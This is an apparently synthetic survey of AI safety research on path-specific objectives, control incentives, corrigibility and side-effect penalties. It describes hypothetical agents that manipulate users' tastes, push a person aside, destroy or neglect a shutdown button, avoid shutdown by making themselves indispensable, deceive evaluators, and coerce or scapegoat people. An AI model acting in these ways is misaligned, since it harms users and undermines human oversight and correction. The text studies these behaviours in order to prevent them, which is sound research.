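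Some methods cover several agents. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes one such method, C3, which fixes the conversation up to a certain point, tries different messages from one agent and compares the results. This gives the total effect of the message, including all the other agents' reactions. Finding out how much of that effect passed through a particular agent would still require constructing the mixed world.

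A replay is useful only if it starts from the same case as the original run. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) shows how a replay can fail to do this. The researchers ran a fixed program, in place of a language model, in a test environment where tools sometimes break at random. They saved snapshots of the environment, restored them, and compared the continuation with the original run. The restored runs differed from the original in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time, because the snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched.

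Five copies restored from the same snapshot had agreed with each other every time, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The final scores had also matched throughout. Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't test whether such small differences change what a language model does. They report that none of the replay methods they reviewed has a published, measured rate of agreement with the original run. Without one, a developer can't tell whether an effect comes from the changed step or from a faulty replay.

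Studies that include human responses over several rounds often use a language model to simulate the person. Noorani and colleagues first tested their limits on counterfactual harm this way. GPT-4o-mini played a person who knew a patient's demographics and first symptoms, and DeepSeek-Chat played an AI that knew other diagnostic evidence. The limits on the AI's suggestions predictably affected the quality of the simulated person's final decisions. Their method improves the final decision without needing a model of how people respond, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came through the person's responses. Estimating an agent-specific effect would show that, but it requires such a model.

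### From effects to blame

A large effect through an agent means that the outcome depended on how that agent responded, whether the response was admirable, careless or automatic. An agent's share of the effect therefore shouldn't be read as a share of the blame. For example, the clinician who saved the patient after E had a clinician-specific effect of +1, and she did nothing wrong.

Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest how the scores could contribute to a judgment of blame. In the failed treatment, they suppose that the clinician could be expected to predict how vasopressors would affect the patient, but not how the AI would respond afterwards, perhaps because she had never worked with this version of it. With the AI's share left out, she would get 73.5% of the blame for accepting ventilation. If she had worked with the same AI for a year, a reviewer might expect her to predict its responses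 too, and she would get all of the blame. The effect scores are the same in both cases, but the judgment about what she could have known is different.

It would also be a mistake to transfer the other 26.5% to the AI. That share reflects how the AI's later recommendations would have helped if she had given vasopressors. It isn't evidence that the recommendations the AI made were bad for the patient's actual condition. The researchers also found the vasopressor alternative by searching a failed case for actions that would probably have prevented the failure, which no clinician can do at the bedside.

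Triantafyllou and colleagues want further empirical studies, and a check that the scores agree with human intuitions and norms, before anyone uses the scores in practice. In *Strategic and counterfactual reasoning in AI-assisted decision making*, Tsirtsis (2025) studied those intuitions by building a model that uses counterfactual simulations to predict how an onlooker divides responsibility between a human and an AI working towards a shared goal. He then compared its predictions with participants' judgments. Such a study can show whether a score matches people's judgments, but not whether those judgments are right, since onlookers may also misjudge what a clinician could have known.

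## Training an agent to pursue effects along permitted paths only

Agent-specific effects help a reviewer judge what an agent has already done. A designer can instead train an agent to maximize a path-specific effect, so that it gets no reward for results it achieves along forbidden paths.

### How an agent gains from changing a user's tastes

A reader's comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) gives the example of a website that offers a user five links, one after another. The user leaves the first time he doesn't click. If the links are about cats, he has a 50% chance of clicking each one he sees. If they are about pandas, he has a 40% chance of clicking the first, but if he does, the post makes him so fond of pandas that he clicks the other four. Five cat links bring in 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.03125 ≈ 0.97 clicks on average, and five panda links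 bring in 5 × 0.4 = 2, so a recommender that maximizes clicks will offer pandas.

Panda posts get more clicks only because they change the user's tastes. If his tastes stayed as cat posts would have left them, he would have a 40% chance of clicking each panda link, and the average would fall from 2 clicks to 0.66.

Carey and colleagues call this a control incentive: the agent could score differently by influencing a variable, so it gains from using that variable as a means. Let *X* be the variable, *R* the agent's total reward and *o* what the agent observes before it decides. There is a control incentive on *X* if, for every optimal policy π, some possible observation *o* and some alternative decision *d* give

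$$E_\pi[R_{X_d}\mid o]\neq E_\pi[R\mid o].$$

The left side is the average reward if the agent acts optimally but *X* takes the value it would have had after *d*. Here the left side is 0.66 and the right side is 2. The difference of −1.34 is the mediated effect, through the user's tastes, of switching from pandas to cats.

An agent has a control incentive over a variable only if it can influence the variable and the variable influences the reward. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, a Mr Jones would like to control the weather, but he has no control incentive because nothing he decides affects it. If a causal graph has no directed path from the decision through the variable to the reward, there is no control incentive, whatever the equations are.

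A path in the graph shows only that an incentive is possible. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves this with a model in which every variable on the path copies the one before it. The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. According to *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024), nobody has yet established how often an incentive is present when the graph allows it.

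When an agent makes several decisions, its incentives at one decision can depend on the others. Carey's example is a two-digit lock that opens with the code 99. An agent that has entered 9 as the first digit has a control incentive on the second, but an agent that has entered 8 has none, because no second digit will open the lock.

A control incentive depends on the task, whereas intention depends on the agent's reasons for choosing its policy. But *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) proves that an agent can intentionally influence a variable only if the graph contains the same kind of path that a control incentive requires.

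### Cutting the paths to a delicate state

The designer can't stop posts from affecting the user's tastes, but she can change what she rewards the recommender for. Carey and colleagues suggested in 2020 rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. Farquhar and colleagues generalized this idea in 2022 into a method called the path-specific objective.

The method is for delicate states, parts of the world that are hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. Farquhar and colleagues say a reward may be hard to write because ranking people's political views may be unethical, or because the law may forbid deliberately moving a market price. It may also be hard if the delicate state is the computer that calculates the reward, since an agent that alters the computer may also remove the penalty for doing so.

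The designer proceeds as follows:

1. She divides the world at each time step into the delicate state *Z* and everything else, *S*.
2. She deletes the arrows that lead into later values of *Z* from the agent's actions and from *S*.
3. She fills in the values *Z* would have had under a default action $\bar a$.
4. She rewards the agent for the total reward calculated with those values.

The second step must also remove the arrows from *S*, because the agent could otherwise influence the delicate state indirectly. For example, a recommender might change how often somebody visits the site, and the visits might then change their tastes.

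For a candidate action *a* and noise *u*, the path-specific objective is

$$R_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}(u)-R_{\bar a}(u).$$

This is the direct effect from the ward example, with the delicate state in place of the clinician's decision and the default action in place of recommendation C. The second term is the same for every candidate action, so training can leave it out. The arrows out of *Z* remain, so the agent can still adapt to a user's tastes. If the default is to offer cats, cat links score 0.97 and panda links 0.66, so the recommender offers cats.

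Beyond a single time step, experiments can't identify these effects, so the designer needs a simulator or an approximation. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to fill in the delicate state:

| Method | Values the designer fills in | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Default policy | What a trusted policy would lead to from the current state | She can simulate the whole system well |
| Assumed drift | What a rule predicts about how the state changes by itself | She knows how it tends to change |
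| Frozen state | A recorded value, such as the current one | She expects it to change little |

They consider the default policy the most principled choice and the other two rougher substitutes. Whichever method the designer uses, the filled-in values must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. If she fills in the values that the agent's own behaviour would produce, she restores the ordinary objective and its incentive.

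The designer also has to choose the default carefully. Suppose she uses the website's old recommender, which always offered pandas, as the trusted policy. The filled-in tastes are then those of a user who has been reading about pandas, so panda links score 2 and cat links score 0.97. The new recommender offers pandas too. It has no control incentive, because changing the user's tastes can't affect its score, but he still ends up just as fond of pandas.

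Farquhar and colleagues showed that several earlier proposals were versions of the same calculation. In one, people give an agent feedback on a different action from the one it took, which makes it harder for an action to corrupt its own evaluation. In another, the designer learns a model of a person's preferences, freezes it and uses it to provide the reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike proposed in 2020 to move recommenders to different groups of users at each step, so that a recommender would benefit less from habits it had created. This only weakens the incentive to create those habits, because each recommender eventually returns to the same users.

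### The person on the path

In the first of two experiments, Farquhar and colleagues simulated an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way takes so long that the reward is only 1. The reward for taking the short way is 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can push him into a river, which earns no reward in itself but clears the short way. An ordinary agent pushes him in and gets the reward of 10.

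Now suppose the designer treats the person's position as delicate and freezes it at its current value. While he is on the path, the calculation keeps him there whatever the agent does. Pushing him and then taking the short way scores 0, because in the calculation he is still blocking it. The long way scores 1, so the agent takes it.

The researchers also tested an agent that acted at random 10% of the time and so sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident. The calculation then freezes him at his current position in the river, so the short way scores 10 and the agent takes it. The researchers wanted the agent to adapt in this way to a change in the delicate state, but not to cause one in order to benefit from it.

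To check the results, they scored each agent with a penalty of 11 for pushing, which the agents had not seen in training.

| Agent | Average reward | Average with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with random actions | 1.43 | 0.9 |

Taking the short way after an accident improves the last figure. After the agent pushes the person, the run scores −1 if it goes the short way and −10 if it goes the long way. But the agent never helps him out of the river, since the objective doesn't reward that either.

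Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a simple penalty would have solved this problem. They chose an example with an obvious right answer so that they could check the method, which they intended for cases where nobody can write the penalty down.

### The recommender experiment

Their second experiment used a recommender simulation from Krueger and colleagues, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, the recommender saw a sample of users and chose a type of article for each. It earned a reward of 1 for every click. Users who clicked became more loyal and so more likely to return. Users also became slightly more interested in whatever they were shown.

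The recommenders learned to predict clicks over 2,000 steps. Every 10 steps, copies of the best ones replaced the worst. Ordinarily, this selection favours recommenders whose users have become more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as acceptable to influence. They then recalculated the selection scores using preferences filled in by each of the three methods. The default policy recommended articles at random, the assumed drift made each user's favourite topic slightly more attractive at every step, and the frozen version kept users' initial preferences.

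Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, and the default policy did slightly better than the others. The recommenders stayed about as accurate as before, and user loyalty changed about as fast. The extra calculation added less than 15% to training time. Moving recommenders between groups of users, as Krueger and colleagues had proposed, reduced drift at first but eventually increased it, because it made the recommenders more accurate.

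More accurate recommenders cause more drift because they show users the same topics more often, and these simulated users grow to like whatever they see. Even a recommender that chose articles at random, and so had no incentive, changed their preferences somewhat. The path-specific objective could remove only the drift that came from the incentive.

The experiment is good evidence that the calculation does what its designers intended in a small simulation, but weak evidence about real recommenders. The researchers specified how preferences change and could read every user's preferences exactly, whereas a company would have to infer them from clicks.

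### Harm without an incentive

An agent that gains nothing from harming a delicate state also has no incentive to be careful with it. Suppose a third route to the ice cream runs along a narrow ledge and gives a reward of 2, but knocks the person into the river half the time. If the routes are scored with the person's position held fixed, the ledge scores 2 and the long way scores 1, so the agent takes the ledge.

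A path-specific objective therefore makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that an agent with no incentive to influence it is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this stability to software that makes you type out a command before it deletes your work, which prevents accidental deletion but not deliberate deletion. They say earlier methods of this kind also relied on an unacknowledged assumption of stability.

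A single example can show that a state is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no way to prove that a state is stable. They suggest that people's political beliefs may be fairly stable because they already withstand influence from many directions. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues don't settle whether these beliefs are stable, because their AI was trying to change people's opinions, whereas stability concerns what happens when an AI has some other aim.

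Stability fails most easily when the content a user already wants also changes his preferences. Carey gives the example of persuasive videos that people would click on even before the videos had changed their preferences. The same thing happens in the panda example if we raise the chance of a first click from 40% to 60%. With the user's tastes held fixed, panda links now score 1.38 and cat links still score 0.97, so the path-specific recommender offers pandas, and the user becomes obsessed with them as a side effect.

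An incentive can also seem to disappear when we change which part of a system we draw as the agent. Carey describes a system that uses Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If we draw the whole system as the agent, the next state of the world lies on a path to its reward, so there can be a control incentive on that state. The next state becomes a side effect if we draw only the part that picks the highest estimate, but the system hasn't changed, and the harm it does may be just as finely tuned to its reward.

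### When another variable acts as a proxy

Armstrong and Gorman argue that an agent can go on manipulating a protected variable even after the designer has removed the control incentive. In their example, an AI chooses a new player's first opponent in a mobile game and is scored on how much the player then spends on weapons. It can choose an expert with a longsword or an equally skilled expert whose weapon looks spectacular and is more expensive, but is no better. A player who loses to the spectacular weapon overrates it and buys it. To remove the AI's incentive to distort the player's ranking of weapons, the designer has the AI predict purchases as if the ranking had not changed.

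This works if the spectacular weapon is also a sword. Either opponent teaches the player that swords are useful, so with his ranking held fixed he would buy the cheaper one. But if the spectacular weapon is a mace, losing to it makes the player overrate maces and also teaches him how to use one.

| Opponent's weapon | What the player learns to use | His ranking | What he buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Both equal | Longsword |
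| Mace | Mace | Mace is better | Mace |
| Mace, with his ranking held fixed | Mace | Both equal | Never observed |

To choose an opponent, the AI has to predict the last row, but its data fit two explanations of why players buy maces. If they overrate maces, this player would buy the longsword, and the correction works. If they have learned to use maces, he would buy the mace, his skill would have become a proxy for his ranking, and the AI would keep matching new players with the mace expert.

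More data may not help much. The AI might eventually meet a player who learned to use the mace without overrating it, but such players may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores the weapons' relative power and buys the mace for its looks. The AI would then base its approach to all players on that artist.

One of the researchers who had defined control incentives replied to the post. He agreed that an AI can affect a variable even when there is no control incentive on it, and said he and his colleagues now preferred the term "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than a side effect, because the AI can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. Armstrong seems right about an AI that learns only from records of actual players. A designer with an accurate simulator could produce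 the missing row, but building the simulator would require knowing why players buy maces.

Another reader suggested holding the player's skill fixed as well as his ranking. This closes one route, and the designer can close others the same way. But each variable she holds fixed leaves the AI less able to increase sales, and the same reader pointed out that choosing opponents at random would be a simpler way to get the same result.

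### Indifference to the off-switch

The most consequential human response to an AI may be switching it off. An agent usually achieves more of its objective if it keeps running, so it may gain from preventing people from telling it to shut down. In their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, Soares and colleagues described an agent that would let its programmers turn it off and would not deceive them. It would also tend to repair a broken shutdown button, or at least report it, and would build other agents only if they accepted correction too.

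One early proposal, utility indifference, gives the agent extra reward as compensation when people tell it to shut down. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 10 if it keeps running and would receive 10 in compensation if somebody told it to stop. It then has no reason to prevent the instruction. But Carey and Everitt (2023) point out in *Human Control* that it has no reason to maintain equipment that it would need only for shutting down. It also has no reason to make sure that people give the right instruction, or to avoid building other agents that ignore instructions.

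Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, worked out a different approach from an idea of Chris Olah's. The agent chooses as if its action had no effect on whether anybody presses the button. Her example is an agent that makes paperclips, with these rewards:

| Action | If the button is not pressed | If the button is pressed |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | 0 | 10 |
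| Press the button, then shut down | 0 | 5 |
| Make ten paperclips, after which people press the button | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make nine paperclips | 9 | 0 |

An ordinary agent destroys the button and makes nine paperclips. Taylor's agent never does, because it chooses as if its action had no effect on the button, so destroying it would only lose a paperclip. That loss protects the button. If the agent could destroy the button and still make ten paperclips, it would have no reason to prefer either action.

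In Taylor's version, the agent's own policy determines the chance of a press that it assumes. If it expects a press, its best action is to shut down, but then nobody presses the button. If it doesn't expect one, its best action is to make ten paperclips, and then people do press it. The only consistent solution is to choose between the two actions at random with equal probability. The agent calculates an average reward of 5 but gets 0 every time. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this circularity by requiring a default that does not depend on the current policy. If the default is to shut down at once, the agent assumes that nobody will press the button, makes ten paperclips, and leaves the button working for people to press.

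Readers of Taylor's post noticed that her agent also ignores evidence about whether people will press the button. Suppose people will press it if and only if a coin lands heads, and the agent sees the coin first. Paperclips are useful only if the button is pressed, and staples only if it isn't. If paperclips are worth slightly more, the agent makes paperclips even after seeing tails. A default policy that starts from the current situation avoids this mistake because that situation includes the coin. If the button is instead frozen at "not pressed", the agent still ignores the coin and acts as if nobody would ever press the button.

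Carey and Everitt classify Taylor's method, which they call causal indifference, as a kind of path-specific objective. They find that it improves on utility indifference because the agent prepares for instructions it doesn't try to influence. Suppose the calculation fixes the chance of a shutdown instruction at 10%, and the agent gets a reward of 10 for obeying one. Repairing its shutdown mechanism then adds 1 to its expected reward. But telling people about a fault that would make them want to shut it down adds nothing, because the calculation keeps the chance at 10% whatever they know.

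Whether such an agent keeps its off-switch working therefore depends on which variable the designer fixes. If she fixes whether a person presses the button, the agent has a reason to repair the wire that connects the button to it, because the wire comes after the fixed variable. If she instead fixes whether the signal reaches the agent, the wire comes before the fixed variable, and the agent loses nothing if the wire breaks.

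Carey and Everitt propose judging the agent by its behaviour towards a particular person instead of by its incentives. They use the example of a chatbot that maximizes the time somebody spends talking to it, and might open a new window after he has asked it to stop. Let *H* = 0 mean that he asks it to shut down and *S* = 0 that it does. Let *V* be how well he fares, with 0 as a neutral level. They set three conditions:

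- **Obedience:** The agent always shuts down when he asks, so $P(S=0\mid do(H=0))=1$.
- **Vigilance:** The agent ensures that he asks whenever, given what he knows, he could expect to do better if it shut down.
- **Caution:** Shutting down would not leave him below the neutral level on average, so $E[V_{S=0}]\ge 0$.

Together, these conditions guarantee that *V* is at least 0 on average. Whenever shutdown would be better for him, he asks for it and the agent obeys. Otherwise, letting the agent continue is at least as good. He therefore does at least as well as he would if the agent always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down would give an average *V* of at least 0. Without the third condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

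The conditions require constant supervision, and they don't prevent every kind of manipulation. Carey and Everitt imagine an agent that cures cancer while manipulating a person into giving it more computing power, and the person may still be better off letting it run. They wrote in 2023 that no algorithm yet satisfied all the criteria that Soares and colleagues set.

### Methods since 2022

The 2022 method assumes that a designer knows what a user would have clicked on if his tastes had not changed. A company can't observe this, so later researchers have tried to infer it. Carey reports that Carroll and others found assumptions in 2022 under which a designer can do so from gradual shifts in the user's behaviour over a long series of recommendations.

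Ward and colleagues applied causal graphs to deception in their 2023 paper *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. They defined deception formally, gave a graphical test for it, and reported using their results to reduce deception in reinforcement learning agents and language models. The language models' goal was to get an evaluator to judge their answers truthful, which a model can do by telling the truth or by exploiting the evaluator's mistakes.

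In 2024, Carroll and others questioned whether any simple objective can handle preferences that an AI is able to change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight definitions of what such an AI should aim for. Each one either risks encouraging undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious. This is a problem for any calculation that permanently freezes a person's preferences, because it leaves out changes that the person might welcome.

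Farquhar and others took a simpler approach in 2025 with MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent learns only from the reward for its current step, which includes an overseer's approval for steps that look useful in the long run. In the panda example, an agent that counts only the next click offers cats, because 50% is more than 40%. The designer doesn't need to identify a delicate state or estimate what it would have been. But MONA removes the reward for every later consequence, including good ones, so the agent can pursue a long-term plan only as far as the overseer recognizes its value. An agent can also still win the overseer's approval with a single misleading step.

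Like path-specific objectives, MONA removes the reward for some of an action's effects, but it selects those effects by when they occur instead of by what they pass through. The researchers tested it on language models in two-step tasks and on simpler agents in longer ones, and found that it could prevent some multi-step strategies for exploiting the reward. It is unclear whether anyone tested the 2022 objective on a language model in 2025 or 2026. Such a test would need an estimate of what each user would have believed after a default conversation, which is much harder to simulate than a person standing on a path.

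## Leaving human reactions out of a side-effect penalty

A path-specific objective stops an agent from gaining by changing a person, but it gives the agent no reason to be careful. A side-effect penalty is meant to supply one, by deducting reward for changes the agent makes to the world beyond its task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward at each step as

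$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}).$$

Here *r* is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state the agent's action leads to, and $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state. The function *d* measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A common baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. People in that world have no action by the agent to react to, so the difference between the two states includes whatever people do because of the agent. The designer has to decide whether the penalty should count those changes.

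### Three plans for one job

Suppose an agent has a job to do in somebody's house and loses one point for every object that ends up different from how it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Without the agent, the owner would have left everything alone. The agent has three plans:

- **Plan a:** It does the job, which changes 1 object. The owner then rearranges 5 others.
- **Plan b:** It does the job and locks the owner out, which changes 2 objects, counting the lock.
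- **Plan c:** It touches nothing and talks the owner into a version of the job that changes 10 objects.

| Changes that count | Plan a | Plan b | Plan c |
|---|---|---|---|
| All changes | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Only the agent's own changes | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If the penalty counts all changes, the agent prefers plan b, then a, then c. If it counts only the agent's own changes, the agent prefers them in the reverse order. Most owners would want plan a, which ranks second in both cases.

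Adjusting the penalty weight β doesn't help. If all three plans earn the same reward for the job, b scores higher than a under the first count and c scores higher than a under the second, for any positive β. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts as the agent runs, and guarantees limits on how often violations occur. But someone still has to decide whether the penalty should count the owner's five rearrangements.

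The full count also creates a control incentive, because the agent can reduce its penalty by controlling what the owner does. The reward for the job itself gives the agent no reason to lock the owner out.

### People who would have acted anyway

Suppose the owner would have rearranged those five objects that day whatever the agent did. If the designer measures changes from how the house looked at the start, plan a still has a penalty of 6 and plan b still has a penalty of 2, so the agent locks him out. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

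They tested for it in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. When the baseline was the starting state, two of the three measures of change led the agent to remove the dish. The third had no influence because it gave the maximum penalty whatever the agent did. When the baseline was the world in which the agent did nothing, the agent left the dish alone under all three measures.

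The do-nothing baseline also works for the owner who was going to rearrange things anyway. Plan a gets a penalty of only 1, because the five objects would also move if the agent did nothing. Plan b gets a penalty of 7 for the job, the lock and the five objects he never got to rearrange. But the baseline protects only what people would have done without the agent, not what they do in response to it, and the simulated diner never responds to anything.

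The formal definition of interference has the same gap. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) say there is an interference incentive if some policy scores better than the default one once the reward for the task is removed. They prove that their method, which rewards an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable, creates no such incentive when the environment is deterministic and the agent gets credit only for tasks that would also have been achievable by default.

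The full count in the house example also passes this test, because when the agent has no job, doing nothing has a penalty of 0 and no plan can have a lower one. But once the job carries a reward, the agent locks out an owner who would only have reacted to it. Locking the owner out does fit the paper's informal description of interference, which is departing from the default for some purpose other than the task.

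Whether a side-effect penalty counts human reactions can depend on when its comparison starts. A penalty that compares the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted can cause what Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In one of their simulations, the agent is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so under some penalties the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

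The designer can avoid this by asking at each step what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. But once the agent has talked the owner into plan c, he will carry it out even if the agent now does nothing, so his ten changes become part of the baseline.

Krakovna and colleagues correct for such delayed effects by projecting both worlds forward, so that the agent is penalized for the owner's ten changes when it persuades him. Their 2020 paper shows that this correction is incomplete. Suppose an agent has to open a door to leave a house, and the wind will then knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so it has no reason to close it. Similarly, an agent that has to give the owner alarming news would be penalized at once for whatever he is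 likely to do in a panic, and would have no reason to calm him down.

### Turner's dilemma

*Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* (Turner, 2018) calls an agent clingy if it avoids having effects itself and also stops people from having them. Turner thinks this happens partly because designers treat people as objects in the world rather than as agents who make choices.

His first remedy changes the comparison. The agent does nothing in the baseline world, but the human acts as if he had seen it carry out its plan. If *X* is the state of the house, π the plan and ∅ doing nothing, the penalty compares

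$$X_{\pi,H_\pi}\quad\text{with}\quad X_{\varnothing,H_\pi}.$$

The owner's five rearrangements now appear in both worlds and cancel out, so the penalty for plan a is 1. This is the direct effect from the response-first split on the ward.

Turner's next example shows where this remedy fails. The agent pushes a vase to the left, and the human then breaks it, which he can do only in its new position. In the baseline world he makes the same movement, but the vase isn't there, so it survives and the agent is penalized for the breakage. The response-first split counts interaction as part of the direct effect, and this breakage is entirely interaction, since it takes both the push and the blow. The treatment-first split would penalize only the push, because it assumes the human acts as he would have if the agent had never touched the vase.

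Turner's solution instead evaluates the plan one step at a time. At each step, the agent identifies the effects that occur only if it takes its next action. It is penalized for those that also occur when it carries out the whole plan, so pushing a vase off a table and then catching it brings no penalty for breakage.

Turner concludes that this cures clinginess but lets the agent avoid the penalty by getting people to cause the side effects instead, for example by threatening them. He later named this scapegoating. If the agent is penalized for everyone's reactions, it gains by taking away people's freedom to act, as in plan b. Penalizing it for none of them is safe only if people can't be manipulated or coerced, as plan c shows. Turner assumes throughout that the agent predicts everything perfectly, so better predictions would not remove the dilemma.

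A reader of the post doubted the first half of it. The reader argued that freezing people in place is itself a large change, so an agent penalized for their reactions might avoid influencing them instead. This is a good reply when people have plans of their own, since locking out the busy owner incurred a penalty of 7. It fails when the lock prevents only a reaction, because the penalty is then just 2.

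Turner raised another problem with using the do-nothing world as the baseline. If people switched on an AI and it did nothing, they would probably conclude that the design had failed and try another. The baseline would then include whatever the next AI did.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) provides some evidence of what happens when language-model agents have to answer for their effects on others. In the study, agents do favours for one another, and some of these favours are traps that can harm an absent team. A penalty for such harm reduced the rate of harm among the trap favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, and reduced the share of all favours that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. The agents became less helpful but did not obstruct anyone, though the penalty covered one specified harm and not every reaction. When an automatic check instead reported the errors that the agents' earlier changes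 had caused, the results suggested that agents could keep granting favours and choose safer ways to do them.

### Counting only changes in how people decide

One solution is to hold people's policies, or rules for acting, fixed but let their actions respond. The agent is then penalized for a person's actions only if he takes them because the agent changed his policy. If the owner always rearranges things after work in the house, plan a has a penalty of 1. If the agent has changed what the owner wants from his house, plan c has a penalty of 10. Plan b still has a penalty of 2, so the agent chooses plan a.

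This works only if the designer keeps the rule narrow. The human in Turner's model also has a policy, which determines how he responds to everything the agent does. If that includes what the agent tells him, then "agree if somebody makes the bigger version sound attractive" is part of the owner's rule, and plan c incurs no penalty. The rule could also include "do as you're told at gunpoint". The designer therefore has to decide which of an agent's possible statements merely inform a person and which change him.

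### Counting only reactions the agent steered towards

Another option is to charge for a reaction only if the agent was trying to bring it about. *The Reasons that Agents Act* sets out Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test for this. Let *U* be the agent's utility, π its plan, $\hat\pi$ an alternative and *Y* the reaction. The agent intends to influence *Y* if

$$E_\pi[U]\le E_{\hat\pi}[U_{Y_\pi}],$$

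which means that the alternative would do at least as well if the reaction were guaranteed to happen anyway. *Y* also has to be minimal, with nothing in it that the test doesn't need.

Suppose the job is worth 10 before any penalty. Plan c earns 10. Doing nothing would also earn 10 if the owner were certain to carry out the bigger version, so the agent steered him towards it. Plan a also earns 10, but doing nothing would earn 0 even if his five rearrangements were guaranteed, so the agent did not steer him towards those. The plans' penalties are now 1, 2 and 10, and the agent again chooses a.

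The result changes if the designer applies the test to each object separately. If only one of the ten objects matters for the job, the agent only needs to guarantee that one, and the rule doesn't penalize the other nine changes. Plan c then gets a penalty of 1, the same as plan a. The designer can avoid this by applying the test to the owner's decision, but the rule still ignores recklessness. If the job predictably left the owner with 500 objects to rearrange, plan a's penalty would still be only 1, because the agent gains nothing from his trouble.

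### Leaving reactions out of the reward as well

The designer could also combine the penalty with a path-specific objective, since the two address different problems. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish between removing an agent's reason to use a delicate state and trying to stop the agent from affecting that state at all. In plan c, the owner's decision is how the agent gets the job done, so the reward for the job gives the agent a control incentive on that decision, whereas in plan a, the owner's rearranging is only a side effect.

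The path-specific reward holds the owner to what he would have done if the agent had done nothing. Plan c then earns nothing, because he would not have done the job. With the job worth 10 and β set to 1, the scores are:

| Reward for the job | Changes that count | Plan a | Plan b | Plan c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | All | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Ordinary | The agent's own | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Path-specific | All | 4 | 8 | −10 |
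| Path-specific | The agent's own | 9 | 8 | 0 |

The agent chooses plan a only under the last combination, where both the reward and the penalty exclude the owner's reactions. With a path-specific reward and a full penalty, the agent can still reduce its penalty by controlling the owner.

Leaving out human reactions seems the best of the three proposals for an agent that works mainly on objects, because the designer doesn't have to classify each reaction. But it too ignores the 500 objects, so it relies on the job being unlikely to provoke harmful reactions. If the job needs the owner's consent and he would not have given it unprompted, the agent also gets no credit for asking, because the calculation assumes he never consents. A chatbot that only gives advice would get no credit or penalty for any of its effects.

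### Changing what the agent is compared with, or what it is scored on

With a different baseline, plan a can have the lowest penalty even when every reaction counts. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy to judge an agent's performance against that of an agent that always delegates to the human. Suppose we use this as the baseline for a penalty, and the owner would have done the job the same way and then rearranged the same five objects. Plan a gets a penalty of 0. Plan b gets 6, for the lock and the five objects he can't rearrange. Plan c gets at least 4, because it changes ten objects where he would have changed six. The difficulty with this baseline is that people often give a job to an agent because they can't do it themselves.

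*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) rewards an agent for increasing people's power instead of for completing a task. Locking the owner out should score badly under this objective, because it takes away most of what he can do in his own house. But the paper acknowledges that an agent might still manipulate people's beliefs, or sometimes refuse to be paused, when this increases total human power. It leaves open whether this would be undesirable.

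Counting changed objects doesn't show whether the agent in plan c described the bigger version honestly or tricked the owner into it, since ten objects change either way. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) assesses the process of manipulation separately from its outcome, by measuring how readily a model uses manipulative cues. A designer could penalize those cues directly. The agent would then be penalized for trying to trick the owner even if he saw through it and changed nothing, but not for an honest description that convinced him.
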